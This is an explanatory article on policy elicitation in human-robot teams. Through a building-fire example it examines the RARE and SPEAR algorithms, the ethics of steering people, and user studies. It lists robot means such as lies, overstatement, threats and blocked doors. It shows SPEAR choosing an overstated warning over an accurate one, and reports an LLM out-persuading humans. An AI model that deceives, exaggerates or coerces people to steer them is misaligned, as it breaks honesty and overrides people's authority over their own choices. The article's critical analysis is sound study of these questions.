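# Policy elicitation in human-robot teams: when a robot may steer a person toward a better outcome, and when it may not

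## What is policy elicitation, and why is it a moral question?

Policy elicitation is a technique from research on human-robot teams. A robot predicts that a human teammate is heading for failure, works out which behaviour would avoid it, and gives the person feedback meant to produce that behaviour, usually a message about the surroundings. In robotics, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and eliciting a policy means getting another party to adopt it. The technique raises an old ethical question about how far anyone may go in changing another person's mind, or path, for a better result.

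The standard example is a building on fire, which *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2025) uses throughout. The version here adds a few details. A visitor is in an unfamiliar office building for a meeting when the alarm goes off. She heads for the entrance she came in by, at the end of the north corridor, because it is the nearest exit she knows. A robot in the hall receives readings from the building's sensors, which show a fire near Conference Room 3, directly on her route. Another exit, to the south, is farther away but clear. The visitor does not know where the fire is, and she will reach the corridor in less than a minute.

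Her policy is to take the shortest way to the nearest exit she knows, though she may never have put it into words. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a robot's policy as "the set of rules governing the actions it takes in different situations", and the description fits a person equally well. To compare policies, researchers use a reward function, which assigns each situation a number for how good or bad it is for the one who acts. In their simulated evacuations, Tabrez and colleagues gave 100 points for reaching an exit, minus 100 for fire and minus 1 for every step. The burning corridor is also a failure state, a situation the system's designer has marked as unacceptable. Tabrez and colleagues write that "failure is a subjective distinction that the domain designer must make". Few designers, for example, would treat a detour that takes the visitor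 another minute as a failure, though it is worse than the ideal route.

The visitor acts on a mental model, which is what she believes about the task, the building and the robot. *A Survey of Mental Modeling Techniques in Human–Robot Teaming* (Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes, 2020) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a "small-scale model" of reality and uses it to predict events. The robot also needs a model of the visitor. It cannot observe her policy, so it has to infer it from her behaviour. She is walking briskly towards the north corridor, so she probably believes it is clear. The robot may also need to estimate what she believes about it, since she will not take a warning very seriously if she thinks it comes from a cleaning machine.

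### The definition and where it comes from

In *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes described a robot that interrupted its human partner in a puzzle game before a losing move. They called this repairing the partner's policy. In the 2020 survey, Tabrez and colleagues used the term "policy elicitation" as another name for "behavior manipulation", a class of problems in which an agent must guide people towards the best policy, or away from possible failure states, so that a task succeeds. *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (2021) used the term in its title and introduced SPEAR, an algorithm for choosing messages. The 2025 journal version gives the fullest statement.

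There Tabrez and colleagues define policy elicitation as guiding an agent from an initial policy, its present behaviour, to a target policy by means of corrective feedback. The feedback is a function U that adds or subtracts points in particular situations. If s stands for a situation and R_init for the reward function the person started with, then

R_updated(s) = R_init(s) + U(s)

The person now adopts the policy with the highest expected total reward under R_updated. The elicitation succeeds if the new policy earns at least τ under the target reward function, where τ is a threshold that a domain expert has set.

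In the fire scene, suppose the visitor stands ten steps from the north exit and twenty-five from the south exit. She values the northern route at 100 − 10 = 90 points and the southern one at 100 − 25 = 75, so she goes north. But one square of the corridor is burning, which lowers the northern route's true value to −10. When the robot reports the fire, U subtracts 100 points from that square. The visitor then compares −10 with 75 and turns south.

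Suppose instead that the robot falsely tells her that the north exit does not open. She no longer counts the 100 points for that exit, so she again values the northern route at −10 and turns south. Under the true rewards, she gets 75 points with either message, so a threshold on results cannot distinguish the honest message from the lie. The formula does not require U to be true, nor does it specify whose values the target reward function should express.

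The paper gives this definition in a section titled "Policy elicitation via social manipulation". In this literature, to manipulate behaviour is simply to change it, though a reader from outside robotics could take the word as an admission of wrongdoing. The same authors also use "manipulate" for a scene in which one robot tells another that an energy drink is not trash and should stay on the table, and nobody would think that this correction wronged the second robot. In *Mediating Trust and Influence in Human-Robot Interaction via Explainable AI*, Tabrez and Hayes similarly write that most robotics research makes robots adapt to people, and that they want robots capable of "manipulating and adapting their teammates' behavior".

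*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) calls a robot's policy influential if the robot's own expected reward goes up and the person follows a different policy than before. In one example, an autonomous car merges into an aggressive driver's lane, which causes the driver to switch to defensive driving. Neither condition requires the person to benefit. The person's benefit matters only if the designer has included it in the robot's reward, as the designer of a car that aims at safe speeds presumably has.

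So we can't tell from the word whether a given act is wrong. In 2020, Tabrez and colleagues named policy elicitation, "manipulating the human in the hopes of achieving some greater good", as a case in which questions of robot ethics become pressing. They added that such behaviour carries no malice and arises from the situation and the needs of cooperation. That may well be right, but people seldom complain of malice when they find out that someone misled them for their own good.

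### Ten ways to turn the visitor round

The robot in the hall has many options besides an exact report of the fire.

| Means | In the fire scene |
|---|---|
| Precise information | "There is a fire near Conference Room 3." |
| Bare warning | "Going that way is a mistake." |
| Order | "Turn round and go to the south exit." |
| Persuasive appeal | "Please think of the people waiting for you at home, and take the south exit." |
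| Nudge | The robot turns up the lights on the way south and leaves the north corridor dim. Both ways stay open. |
| Silence about something upsetting | The robot gives directions to the south exit and does not mention that the fire has already injured two people. |
| Overstatement | "The north half of the building is on fire." In fact only part of one corridor is. |
| Lie | "The north exit does not open." In fact it does. |
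| Threat | "If you go that way, I will report you and you will lose your access to this building." |
| Blocked door | The robot parks across the door to the north corridor, and the visitor cannot get past. |

Steering is a neutral word for all of these, and for any other way a robot deliberately changes what a person does. Not all steering is policy elicitation in the strict sense, because the 2025 definition requires a communicative act, which excludes the blocked door. The 2020 survey was broader and included both blocking an evacuee's path and giving a spoken update ("fire in next hallway") as examples. The moral question does not depend on which definition is used, because a designer who rules out one of the ten will probably use another.

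Tabrez and Hayes distinguish descriptive guidance, which describes the situation and leaves the choice of action to the person, from prescriptive guidance, which specifies the action to take. Among the examples above, the report about Conference Room 3 is descriptive and the order is prescriptive. The lie about the exit is also descriptive in form, so the distinction doesn't separate honest guidance from dishonest guidance.

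The most exact message is not always the most useful. Tabrez and colleagues point out that someone in the building for a meeting may not know how to change her route on hearing of a fire near Conference Room 3, because she may never have noticed the room numbers. She can act at once on "The north half of the building is on fire." That message is not quite true, but their method permits overstatement and understatement where the shared vocabulary is too coarse for anything better. Tabrez (2023), in *Effective Human-Machine Teaming through Communicative Autonomous Agents that Explain, Coach, and Convince*, concludes from the same two messages that an explanation has to fit what the recipient knows about the world.

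The means also differ in how they affect the visitor's reasoning. The precise report gives her a real problem in the corridor to consider, while the threat gives her one that the robot itself would create. The order and the bare warning give her nothing to consider except the robot's authority or her trust in it. The blocked door removes the option without changing her beliefs or preferences.

### Her welfare and her say

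The choice among these means involves two values, the visitor's welfare, here meaning her life and health, and her authority over her own choices. She is entitled to decide where she walks, based on reasons she can examine. In the plain version of the scene, the two values hardly conflict. She wants to get out alive but has made a factual mistake, and a true report that she can use serves both.

They diverge when the robot's report fails to change what she does, or when the robot's model of her predicts that it will fail. She may not believe a machine, or she may be too frightened to take in a sentence about room numbers. She may also believe the report and go north anyway, because the colleague she came with is still in Conference Room 3.

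The visitor who goes back for a colleague is the hardest case for the formal model. Tabrez and colleagues assume that people plan competently and that their poor choices come from a "misguided reward function". That fairly describes a visitor who has not heard about the fire. It is much less clear that the visitor going back for a colleague is misguided, since she gives weight to something the designer left out or rated lower. The formula treats the two visitors alike because each has a reward function that differs from the target. The paper's terms also suggest that the person being corrected is the one in error: whoever corrects is the "expert" and whoever is corrected is the "novice". The robot may well be the expert on where the fire is, but better sensors would not settle how much risk a colleague's life is worth to the visitor. Tabrez and colleagues do allow the threshold τ to vary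 with each user's tolerance for risk, but they expect an expert to adjust it.

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. A robot that parks across the door to save the visitor from burns is clearly acting paternalistically, and many people would say the same of a robot that lies to her for that purpose. Telling her where the fire is doesn't interfere with her choice, as long as she remains free to ignore the information. Consent, which is permission given freely by someone who understands what she is permitting, is relevant to all these cases. A visitor who agreed at the reception desk that robots may close off corridors during a fire is in a different position from one who has never seen the robot before.

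### What it adds that they are a team

Researchers call the robot a teammate, and people expect things of a teammate that they would not expect of a bystander. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines a team as an interdependent group whose members have their own roles and responsibilities and work together toward a particular goal. According to the report, an AI system can be a member without being humanlike, and calling it a teammate does not imply any loss of human control. How much control one member has over another depends on the mission or task. So being a teammate is not enough to show that the robot may give the visitor orders.

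The visitor and the robot may not be a team. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, examined 53 experimental papers and found five distinct kinds of team. Some teams are ad hoc, meaning that they form for a specific event, such as an emergency, and then disband. Members' work can include advising, which gives the adviser no authority over the person advised. The situation in the hall is probably closest to an ad hoc team with an adviser. But researchers also tend to think of teams as formed intentionally and lasting for more than one interaction, and the visitor came for a meeting, not to join a team.

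Hughes and Habli also ask what it means to share a goal with an AI, and at what level to describe that goal. The visitor and the robot share the high-level goal of getting people out of the building alive, but their more specific goals may differ. The building's operator may have set the robot to empty the building as fast as possible, while the visitor wants to leave with her colleague. The shared goal gives the robot a reason to help her, but it does not mean she has accepted every sub-goal in its programming.

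The robot and the visitor also know different things. The National Academies committee expects knowledge to differ across a team whose members have different roles, and holds that members must share what they know when it is critical to the task. Silence between teammates is therefore more serious than silence between strangers. The robot's only reason to intervene is that it has better information, which is also why the visitor cannot check its message. To her, "the north exit does not open" and "there is a fire near Conference Room 3" are equally believable. She may also know things the robot doesn't, such as that her colleague uses a wheelchair and cannot manage the stairs on the southern route.

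*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) sorts teamwork functions by who leads them. The robot leads detection, the human typically chooses the response, and both carry it out. Policy elicitation falls between detection and choice. For example, a robot detects a fire, as its role requires, and then chooses what to tell the person based on the response each message will produce. The person still decides what to do, but uses information the robot selected with the outcome in mind.

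Time pressure makes every part of this harder. With ten minutes, the robot could give the exact report, answer questions, show the visitor a floor plan and ask whether she wants help. If it has only thirty seconds, it may get one sentence, and asking for her consent would take up that sentence.

Her choice also affects other people. Visitors behind her may follow her into the corridor, and firefighters may have to go in after her. If she opens the door, smoke may spread into a stairwell full of people leaving. A robot that blocks the door for their sake is not acting paternalistically, even though she meets the same obstacle as if it had blocked the door for her own sake.

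## How does a robot work out what to say?

To get the visitor to turn around by speaking to her, a robot must estimate what she does not know and find a sentence that will tell her. Two algorithms from the University of Colorado Boulder attempt this. RARE (Reward Augmentation and Repair through Explanation, 2019) picks the one missing fact whose correction would help the person most. SPEAR (Single-shot Policy Elicitation for Augmenting Rewards), published in 2021 and in a fuller version in 2025, looks for the phrases that take the least effort to communicate and will still change the person's route.

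A small building can illustrate both. A visitor stands four steps from the exit she came in by. The first three steps would take her through the three cells of a centre hallway, and the third cell is on fire. Another exit is nine steps away by a safe route. The rewards are the same as before (100 for an exit, −100 for fire, −1 for each step). She doesn't account for the fire, so she values the short route at 100 − 4 = 96 points and the long one at 100 − 9 = 91. She takes the short route, which is actually worth 96 − 100 = −4.

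### RARE and the missing fact

In RARE, the true reward function has separate components, and the person may know only some of them. Tabrez and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a grid that has a reward of 10 points in one corner and 100 in another. Somebody who walks to the 10 points is either planning badly or unaware of the 100, and RARE always assumes they are unaware.

For each combination of components the visitor might know, the robot works out how a sensible person with only that knowledge would behave. It then calculates how likely such a person would be to take the steps the visitor actually took. It does this with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of a process whose changing states are hidden but produce observable signs, as an infection affects a patient's daily temperature readings. RARE has one hidden Markov model for each candidate reward function, and the visitor's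 walk towards the hallway fits the models in which she has not heard about the fire.

The paper turns these probabilities into weights by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. The resulting weights differ surprisingly little. Suppose her steps have a probability of 0.5 if she does not know about the fire and 0.01 if she does. Dividing 0.5 by the sum of the two probabilities would put 98% on her not knowing. The paper's formula puts only 62% on it, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so e raised to them lies between 1 and about 2.7. A robot that used the formula as printed would probably need to watch her for a while before it was confident of anything. Tabrez and colleagues offer the formula as one proposal and call the choice of formula an important design decision.

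The robot also has to decide whether to speak. RARE treats this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which the robot can see only part of the situation and must weigh the possibilities for the rest. The robot can see the physical scene but not what the person knows, which is recorded as a yes-or-no entry for each reward component. It can act physically, such as by placing a block in a game, or it can tell the person about a component, which changes that entry from no to yes. Talking does not advance the task by itself, so it belongs in the plan only when the improvement in the person's later behaviour is worth more than what the robot could have done meanwhile.

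The robot uses simulations to choose the content of its message. In the first, a simulated person follows the visitor's estimated policy to the end, and the robot adds up the true rewards. It then repeats the simulation with people who each know one additional component that the visitor doesn't. The robot puts the component that raises the total most into a template, roughly "If you do this, you will fail in that place, because of this." For the visitor, knowing about the fire raises the total from −4 to 91, so the robot mentions the fire.

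However, adding one component at a time can fail. Suppose the visitor doesn't know about the second exit either. If the robot tells her only about the fire, she still takes the short route, because she knows of no other exit and −4 points is better than losing a point per step indefinitely. If it tells her only about the second exit, she compares 96 with 91 and again takes the short route. She would take the second exit if she knew both facts, but neither fact improves the result on its own, so the search finds nothing for the robot to say.

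Tabrez and colleagues point out two other weaknesses. The number of combinations doubles with every component, so the three components in their puzzle game give eight combinations, while twenty would give more than a million. RARE also handles only rewards that the person is missing, not ones she has imagined. A visitor who wrongly believes that the southern stairs are burning is imagining a penalty that no candidate model contains.

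### SPEAR and the cheapest phrase

Tabrez (2024), in *Autonomous Policy Explanations for Effective Human-Machine Teaming*, moves on from RARE because it is slow and its explanations lack context. For example, the robot may identify the right fact but explain it by referring to a conference room the visitor has never noticed.

SPEAR therefore starts from a stock of phrases that the listener should be able to understand. Each phrase stands for a predicate, a test that is either true or false of any situation. "In the centre hallway" is true of only three cells in the small building. The robot can also combine predicates ("in the centre hallway and carrying a fire extinguisher"), so ten basic predicates yield up to 1,023 combinations.

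As in RARE, the robot first estimates the person's reward function from their behaviour. In the evacuation tests, the program observed a simulated person exploring a building without a fire, for example 25 times in a grid of 1,600 cells, and gradually learned which exits that person had found. The robot then simulates where the estimated policy leads. It keeps a running total of the true rewards along the way, and whenever the total is at or below a floor called R_L, it adds the cell to a list of places to warn about. The visitor's total is −1 after the first hallway cell, −2 after the second and −103 after the third, which is burning, so with a floor of −50 the list contains only the third cell. Where movement is partly random, the robot runs the simulation several times. In one set of tests, the simulated person took the intended step only 85% of the time, and each warning was based on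 ten runs.

The robot must then put the list into words. Computer scientists call this a set cover problem: given a list of items and a collection of overlapping groups, each with a weight, find the groups with the lowest total weight that together contain every item. Here the items are dangerous cells, and each phrase stands for the group of cells it describes. SPEAR writes the problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. The variable x_j is 1 if the robot uses phrase j and 0 if it does not.

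Minimise: Σ_j c_j x_j + L Σ_k Σ_j v_kj x_j

Subject to: Σ_j u_ij x_j ≥ 1 for every dangerous cell i

The first sum adds up the costs c_j of the chosen phrases. In the second, v_kj is 1 if phrase j covers cell k of the route the robot wants the person to take, and L is a very large number, so any warning that covers part of that route adds a heavy penalty. The constraint requires every dangerous cell to be covered by at least one chosen phrase, where u_ij is 1 if phrase j covers dangerous cell i.

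Tabrez and colleagues suggest the length of a phrase as one possible measure of its cost. Suppose that in the small building each word adds one point to the cost, and that L is 1,000. The desired route is ten cells long, counting the one where the visitor is standing.

| Phrase | Word cost | Cells of the safe route covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The centre hallway is on fire." | 6 | 0 | 6 |
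| "The north end of the centre hallway is on fire." | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| "The building is on fire." | 5 | 10 | 10,005 |

The robot says that the centre hallway is on fire. In the definition's notation, U subtracts 100 points from each of the three hallway cells. The visitor now values the short route at 96 − 300 = −204, so she takes the long one. Under the true rewards she earns 91 points, which meets the success condition if an expert has set the threshold τ at, say, 80.

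But only one of the three cells is burning. The accurate phrase would have lowered her estimate of the short route to −4, and she would still have taken the long route. The program rejects that phrase because it is four words longer.

### Safe places can be called dangerous at no cost

*One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (2021) openly acknowledges that SPEAR's descriptions can be inaccurate. One of its figures shows a person's beliefs after hearing that the centre hallway is on fire, including some fires that do not exist. According to the paper, SPEAR looks for an approximate description, "accepting inaccuracy if necessary so long as it still achieves the same outcome". The words "if necessary" make the program sound stricter than it is, because in the example it chose an inaccurate phrase when an accurate one was available.

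The reason is that one coverage table has rows only for the dangerous cells on the list, and the other has rows only for the cells of the desired route. The objective therefore doesn't penalise a phrase for calling a safe place dangerous unless that place is on the desired route. A phrase that calls half the building dangerous is penalised no more than an equally short one that describes a single fire, as long as it doesn't call any of the desired route dangerous.

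The extra false belief does no harm on this walk to this exit, but the visitor keeps it afterward. If smoke closed the southern route a minute later, and the nearest refuge were a room off the first hallway cell, she would rate the way there 100 points worse than it is. She might also phone a colleague on the other side of the building, whose way out includes the first two hallway cells, and repeat what the robot told her. SPEAR plans for one listener and one route, so its calculation includes neither of these risks.

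The remedy looks fairly simple, because Tabrez and colleagues let designers set the cost of each phrase to suit the task. A designer could, for example, add three points for each safe cell that a phrase wrongly describes as burning. The hallway phrase would then have a cost of 6 + 6 = 12, while the accurate one would stay at 10. The robot would overstate only when no accurate description was available or the accurate one was much longer. Designers can therefore penalize overstatement and still use SPEAR, though whether a robot may overstate at all is a separate question.

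A limited vocabulary can also change where the person ends up. Suppose the only phrase that covers the burning cell also covers the last part of the nine-step route. The program can still find a solution, but its objective value is above L. SPEAR then penalises the overlapping cells in its own copy of the true reward function, as if they were dangerous, and plans again. If the phrase does not cover a third exit fourteen steps away, the robot sends the visitor there. She walks five extra steps and earns 86 points instead of 91 because the robot lacks a more precise phrase. If no combination of phrases covers the dangerous cells, the algorithm stops without giving a message.

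### Is it fast enough?

Set cover is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. In practice, SPEAR's computing time grew only in proportion to the number of phrases, and it found an answer within 50 seconds when choosing from nearly 10,000. An earlier method, which Hayes and Shah published in 2017, used the Quine–McCluskey algorithm to find the shortest logical expression that exactly matches a given set of cases. That method took 60 to 120 seconds with 10 phrases on similar hardware, and its computing time rose exponentially as phrases were added.

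The 2021 paper gives two reasons for the difference. SPEAR works out in advance which cells each phrase covers, and it accepts approximate descriptions. In the paper's example, two cells of the central hallway are burning and no phrase describes exactly those two, so the older method would search for an exact match and fail. Some of SPEAR's advantage therefore comes from allowing descriptions that are not quite true.

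Fifty seconds would still use up nearly all the time the visitor has, though a real building would hardly need 10,000 phrases. Searches for an alternative route take longer because the program has to solve the whole problem several times. Larger buildings also slow it down. Tabrez and colleagues conclude that simplifying the map would help more than shortening the list of phrases.

In these tests, rewards rose substantially after the robot's message, in buildings with and without random movement. But the simulated people believed every message and took each phrase to mean exactly what the robot meant, so experiments are needed to find out how real people would respond.

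### Choices built into the method

People have to settle several moral questions that can't be settled mathematically before the robot can say anything. One is whose reward function counts as the true one. RARE requires a complete specification of that function. The rules of a puzzle game supply one, but in a fire, somebody has to choose the reward values, even if sensors can locate the flames.

Even the simple rewards used in the simulations include a judgement about how much danger is acceptable for a shorter walk. The short route through the burning cell scores −4 points, while a safe route of 105 steps scores −5. A robot using these rewards would have no reason to correct someone who walked through the fire to avoid the longer walk. The rewards were adequate for a simulation, and nobody proposes using them in a real building. But any set of rewards includes some trade-off between danger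 and distance that the visitor has not chosen.

The expert who tunes the system also chooses R_L, the running total at which the robot counts the visitor as failing. With R_L at −50, the robot warns her about the burning cell. At −150, her total never falls that low, so the robot lets her walk into the fire without warning her. At −8, the robot would flag the eighth step of the safe route, because a long walk would itself count as failure. Tabrez and colleagues suggest that the expert could be lenient with novices who are learning gradually and strict where the stakes are high.

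RARE also assumes that the person is wrong about the facts, but a visitor may take the short route because she is going back for her colleague. Every candidate RARE considers for her reward function is a reduced version of the robot's own. Suppose the colleague is in a room off the second hallway cell, and reaching him is worth 150 points to her. Even with full knowledge of the fire, she values the short route at about 146 points and the long one at 91. No candidate includes the colleague, so RARE infers that she doesn't know about the fire. If she keeps going after the robot has told her about it, a human helper would start to wonder what she wanted, but RARE has no remaining hypothesis that fits her behavior.

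*More Than Irrational* (2025), a paper on assistants for people with biased beliefs, also attributes the problem to the person's beliefs. Its assistant's reward, however, is the task reward minus a penalty for each intervention, which gives the assistant some reason to leave people alone. SPEAR penalizes the robot for the words it uses, but its constraint requires the robot to cover every cell on the list.

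The remaining assumptions are more technical, and at least one of them may not hold in a fire. Tabrez and colleagues assume that the way the environment works stays constant while the robot gives its advice, so a route that is good now will still be good when the person walks it. But fire spreads, and a visitor who has just given up the north exit may find the south exit full of smoke. They also assume that people understand the phrases, which they checked in user studies, and they acknowledge that designers may have to write new phrases by hand for every setting. The advice also gets worse if the robot's estimate of the person's reward function is poor.

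### Language models and other successors

Some later systems also model a teammate but use different rules for when to speak. In *GOMA* (2024), an assistant compares its own beliefs with its estimate of the person's and mentions only the differences that matter to the goal. It was tested in a cooking game and a simulated household, without physical robots. *Socratic* (2025) describes a coach for human teams that learns a model of their behaviour from data and measures its success by the team's reward minus a penalty for its interruptions. The learned model was far from perfect, completing the sub-task it was given 79% of the time in one setting and 58% in a flood rescue.

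Tabrez and colleagues want to add a large language model to SPEAR. The model would generate phrases for new settings and replace the fixed templates with conversation, while the predicates would keep its statements tied to the map. The researchers did not use a language model for the whole task because, they wrote in 2025, such models "currently fall short in planning and reasoning capabilities" and lack grounding in the real world.

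The first half of that objection is out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models 360 newly generated planning tasks and checked every plan with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, and the best conventional planner solved 234. When the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings, Gemini still solved 231. GPT-3.5 had solved none. The models need far more computing power than the planners, which run on a single processor core.

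A language model that plans well may still be poorly grounded in its surroundings. It could report a fire that doesn't exist, and Tabrez warns that such hallucinations can have catastrophic consequences where safety is critical. For policy elicitation, the robot needs accurate information about where the fire is and what the person believes and wants, which is harder to get than a route out of a small building.

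*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a language model where RARE uses hidden Markov models. In its joint construction task, the robot must infer the person's private target. The language model predicts what she would do for each target she might have, and a second prompt compares those predictions with what she has done. This gives a probability for each target, which the robot updates as she places or removes pieces and sends messages. The robot is inferring what the person wants, whereas in RARE it infers which facts she has missed. Such a robot could at least consider that the visitor is looking for somebody, if the designer had included that possibility.

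Language models may also persuade people without working out what they believe. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, set up a game about three policy proposals. The target lacked four of nine facts about them. Two of the missing facts would lead the target to choose the persuader's preferred proposal, but all four would lead the target to choose a different one, so the persuader had to share some facts and withhold others.

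When the target was a strictly rational program and persuaders could see its knowledge and values, an April 2025 version of OpenAI's o3 succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 22% for human persuaders. When persuaders had to ask for this information, o3 succeeded 6% of the time and people 29%. In that condition, o3 also revealed about twice as many facts as people did and asked fewer questions. So far, this suggests that o3 could choose the right message only if it was given the equivalent of the person's reward function.

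When humans played the target, the persuader again had to discover the target's knowledge and values, but o3 now succeeded in 51% of games and human persuaders in 34%. The samples were small, at 43 and 44 games. Moore and colleagues think o3's success may be partly due to rhetoric and to human targets being more forthcoming than the program. This is a problem for policy elicitation, because a persuasive language model could misjudge the visitor and still get her to turn round. If a robot built on SPEAR made the same mistake, its message might well fail, which would at least be a sign that its model of her was wrong.

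SPEAR describes the situation, but newer systems may instead tell the person what to do. In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026), a language model acts as a coordinator who gives calm guidance over the radio. In one version, a conventional search algorithm produced a table of objects, with their distances and whether the operator could reach them, and the model turned the table into directions. The prompt required instructions by compass direction with "no coordinates, step counts, or visible reasoning". This guidance is prescriptive by design, because the operator hears which way to go but not why.

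*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the German Aerospace Center that lets a user correct a wheelchair-mounted robot arm. When the user asks, for example, why the robot cannot open a drawer, a language model compares the question with the robot's records of objects, actions and the current scene. The robot then explains that, according to its records, the drawer is already open. It does not need a complete model of the user to do this. If the user replies that the drawer is closed, the robot corrects its record. In RARE and SPEAR, only the robot can correct the person.

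Besch and colleagues designed this for a home, where the user can see the drawer. Since the visitor cannot see the corridor, it would be dangerous for the robot to delete a fire from its map when she says there is none. But she knows that her colleague cannot manage the southern stairs, and the robot should believe her about that.

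## Do reasons work better than bare warnings and orders?

RARE and SPEAR both give the person a fact to act on, where a simpler robot would say only "stop" or "go south". Experiments with human participants suggest that people heed a warning more often when they hear the reason for it, and that people given reasons understand their situation much better than those given only instructions. But a reason can also lead people to accept bad advice, and researchers have barely studied this in robot experiments.

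### The same warning, with and without a reason

In 2019, Tabrez and colleagues tested RARE by having 26 people each play a colour version of Sudoku with a robot arm. The player and the robot filled opposite halves of a six-by-six board with coloured blocks. No row could contain the same colour twice, and no block could touch another of its colour, even at a corner. Blocks stayed where they were put, so one bad move could make the puzzle unsolvable. To give the robot time to speak, players had to set each block aside and do a multiplication problem before placing it.

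Six players made no mistake that called for a warning. Of the other twenty, half heard only that their move would make them fail, and half also heard which rule they would break. They could all still take the block back after the warning. Eight of the ten who heard the bare warning went on to make an irreversible mistake, compared with two of the ten who heard the reason. One of those two had been too absorbed to take in the warning, and the other had started to see the robot as a competitor. Most of the players who ignored the bare warning said they hadn't trusted the robot. Their move looked legal, and the warning included no reason they could check.

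With groups of ten, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 2% of the time. But Tabrez and colleagues had not predicted the gap. They had expected the bare warning only to slow people down. The players were also aged 18 to 30, all had a background in science or engineering, and most knew robots fairly well. Losing a puzzle had no consequences for them, whereas someone in a smoky corridor might turn round at the first warning, or might not hear it. A reason is also unusually easy to check in Sudoku because the whole board is in view, while the visitor cannot see the fire.

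Two players who had heard only the bare warning said the robot should have been more forceful. One of them complained in the same sentence that it gave no reasons. The players made these remarks after losing, when they knew the robot had been right, so the remarks shouldn't be treated as permission for stronger means. If a mistaken robot had stopped them from making a good move, they would probably have felt differently.

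### Knowing what to do and knowing why

A later online study by Tabrez and colleagues compared descriptive guidance with prescriptive guidance. The 38 participants were given five tasks about crossing a grid, rescuing people from a fire and clearing a table. They chose a course of action, received guidance and chose again. Half received descriptive guidance about the situation, such as "There are bad rewards in the purple and orange cells." The other half received a prescriptive step-by-step plan, which GPT-4 had written and experts had checked.

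| Average result | Descriptive | Prescriptive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final choices, out of 5 | 4.31 | 4.74 |
| Tasks understood correctly, out of 5 | 4.11 | 1.82 |
| Trust, out of 7 | 5.83 | 4.66 |

Tabrez and colleagues treat the first row as a tie. The plans came out slightly ahead, and with 19 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for them. The gap in understanding is far too large to be chance, but it is partly due to the descriptions containing facts about the task that the plans left out. These participants were more varied than the Sudoku players, with ages from 19 to 70 and only 16% working in science or engineering.

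The gap matters morally because the plan could have been wrong. All the guidance in the study was correct, so following it blindly did no harm. But people given a plan understood fewer than two of the five tasks on average, and in the others they could hardly have noticed a wrong instruction. One participant said they followed the directions "closely and ignored what I first selected".

Suppose the robot sends the visitor south because it has not detected that smoke has reached the southern stairs. If it has told her that the fire is near Conference Room 3, smelling smoke ahead gives her a reason to stop and think. If it has only told her to go south, she may assume that it has already accounted for the smoke. A false description of the fire would not protect her in this way.

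A robot can also combine the two kinds of guidance. In *Descriptive and Prescriptive Visual Guidance to Improve Shared Situational Awareness*, Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes (2022) had 19 people search a grid of boxes for four virtual mines. The players wore augmented-reality headsets, which add images to the wearer's view. A simulated drone with an imperfect sensor searched alongside them. In one round, arrows showed players where to go next. In another, a heat map showed how likely each box was to contain a mine. In the last round, players had both.

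Players ranked the three for trust, with 3 the highest. The arrows averaged 1.32, the heat map 2.16 and the combination 2.52. Players were also faster with the combination than with the heat map alone, taking 237 seconds instead of 297. They took 253 seconds with the arrows. Everyone played the combined round last, so practice may explain some of its speed.

Players found it frustrating that the arrows changed direction whenever the drone received new readings. One complained that "you couldn't see why the system was changing its mind." With arrows alone, some players assumed that every suggestion was right and others ignored good ones. Those who strayed from the arrows tended to need more moves. In the combined round, straying was not clearly linked to needing more moves, perhaps because players could see when it made sense. The visitor could get the same combination in two sentences: "Take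 the south exit. The north corridor is on fire."

Short reasons are often imprecise, and some people prefer them. In another study by Tabrez and colleagues, 12 graduate researchers in AI and robotics compared three kinds of message. One gave coordinates, one described the relevant cases exactly ("the red cereal and purple cereal"), and one used a broader phrase ("cereals"). Nine of the twelve chose the broad version for future tasks, mainly because it was concise and easy to understand. Participants had already seen the right behaviour when they ranked the messages, so they were not relying on the messages to make a decision. Tabrez and colleagues asked them about usefulness and clarity, but not whether they would mind a message that called a safe place dangerous.

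### Reasons that persuade and reasons that inform

A justification is the reason a robot gives for a warning or recommendation. *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, 2023) examines when a robot should give one and what it should contain. Its method compares the robot's plan for the person with the plan the person probably has in mind. The robot gives a justification only if the plans differ enough in route or expected reward to warrant an interruption. Ten graduate students watched recordings of a treasure hunt and rated the usefulness of each explanation from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.34 when the robot explained on every turn and 2.74 when it explained on every fourth turn. It was 4.16 when the robot gave as few explanations as on the every-fourth-turn schedule but used the method to decide when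 to give them.

In the main experiment, 91 people played the treasure hunt online while drones suggested routes. When the suggested route changed sharply, some players saw the evidence, which was the estimated chance of finding treasure at the old and new destinations. Others saw a predicted payoff, such as how many treasures each route would yield. A control group was given no reason.

| Average result | Payoff | Evidence | No reason |
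|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the advice | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| Treasures found | 8.89 | 7.38 | 6.32 |
| Seconds per move when the route changed | 1.70 | 2.93 | 1.85 |
| Trust, out of 7 | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |

Players who saw the evidence thought for longer and trusted the drones more than players who saw payoffs, but they followed the advice hardly more often than players who saw no reason. Players who saw payoffs followed the advice most often and trusted the drones least. A designer therefore has to decide what a reason should achieve, such as compliance or trust, before judging whether it works.

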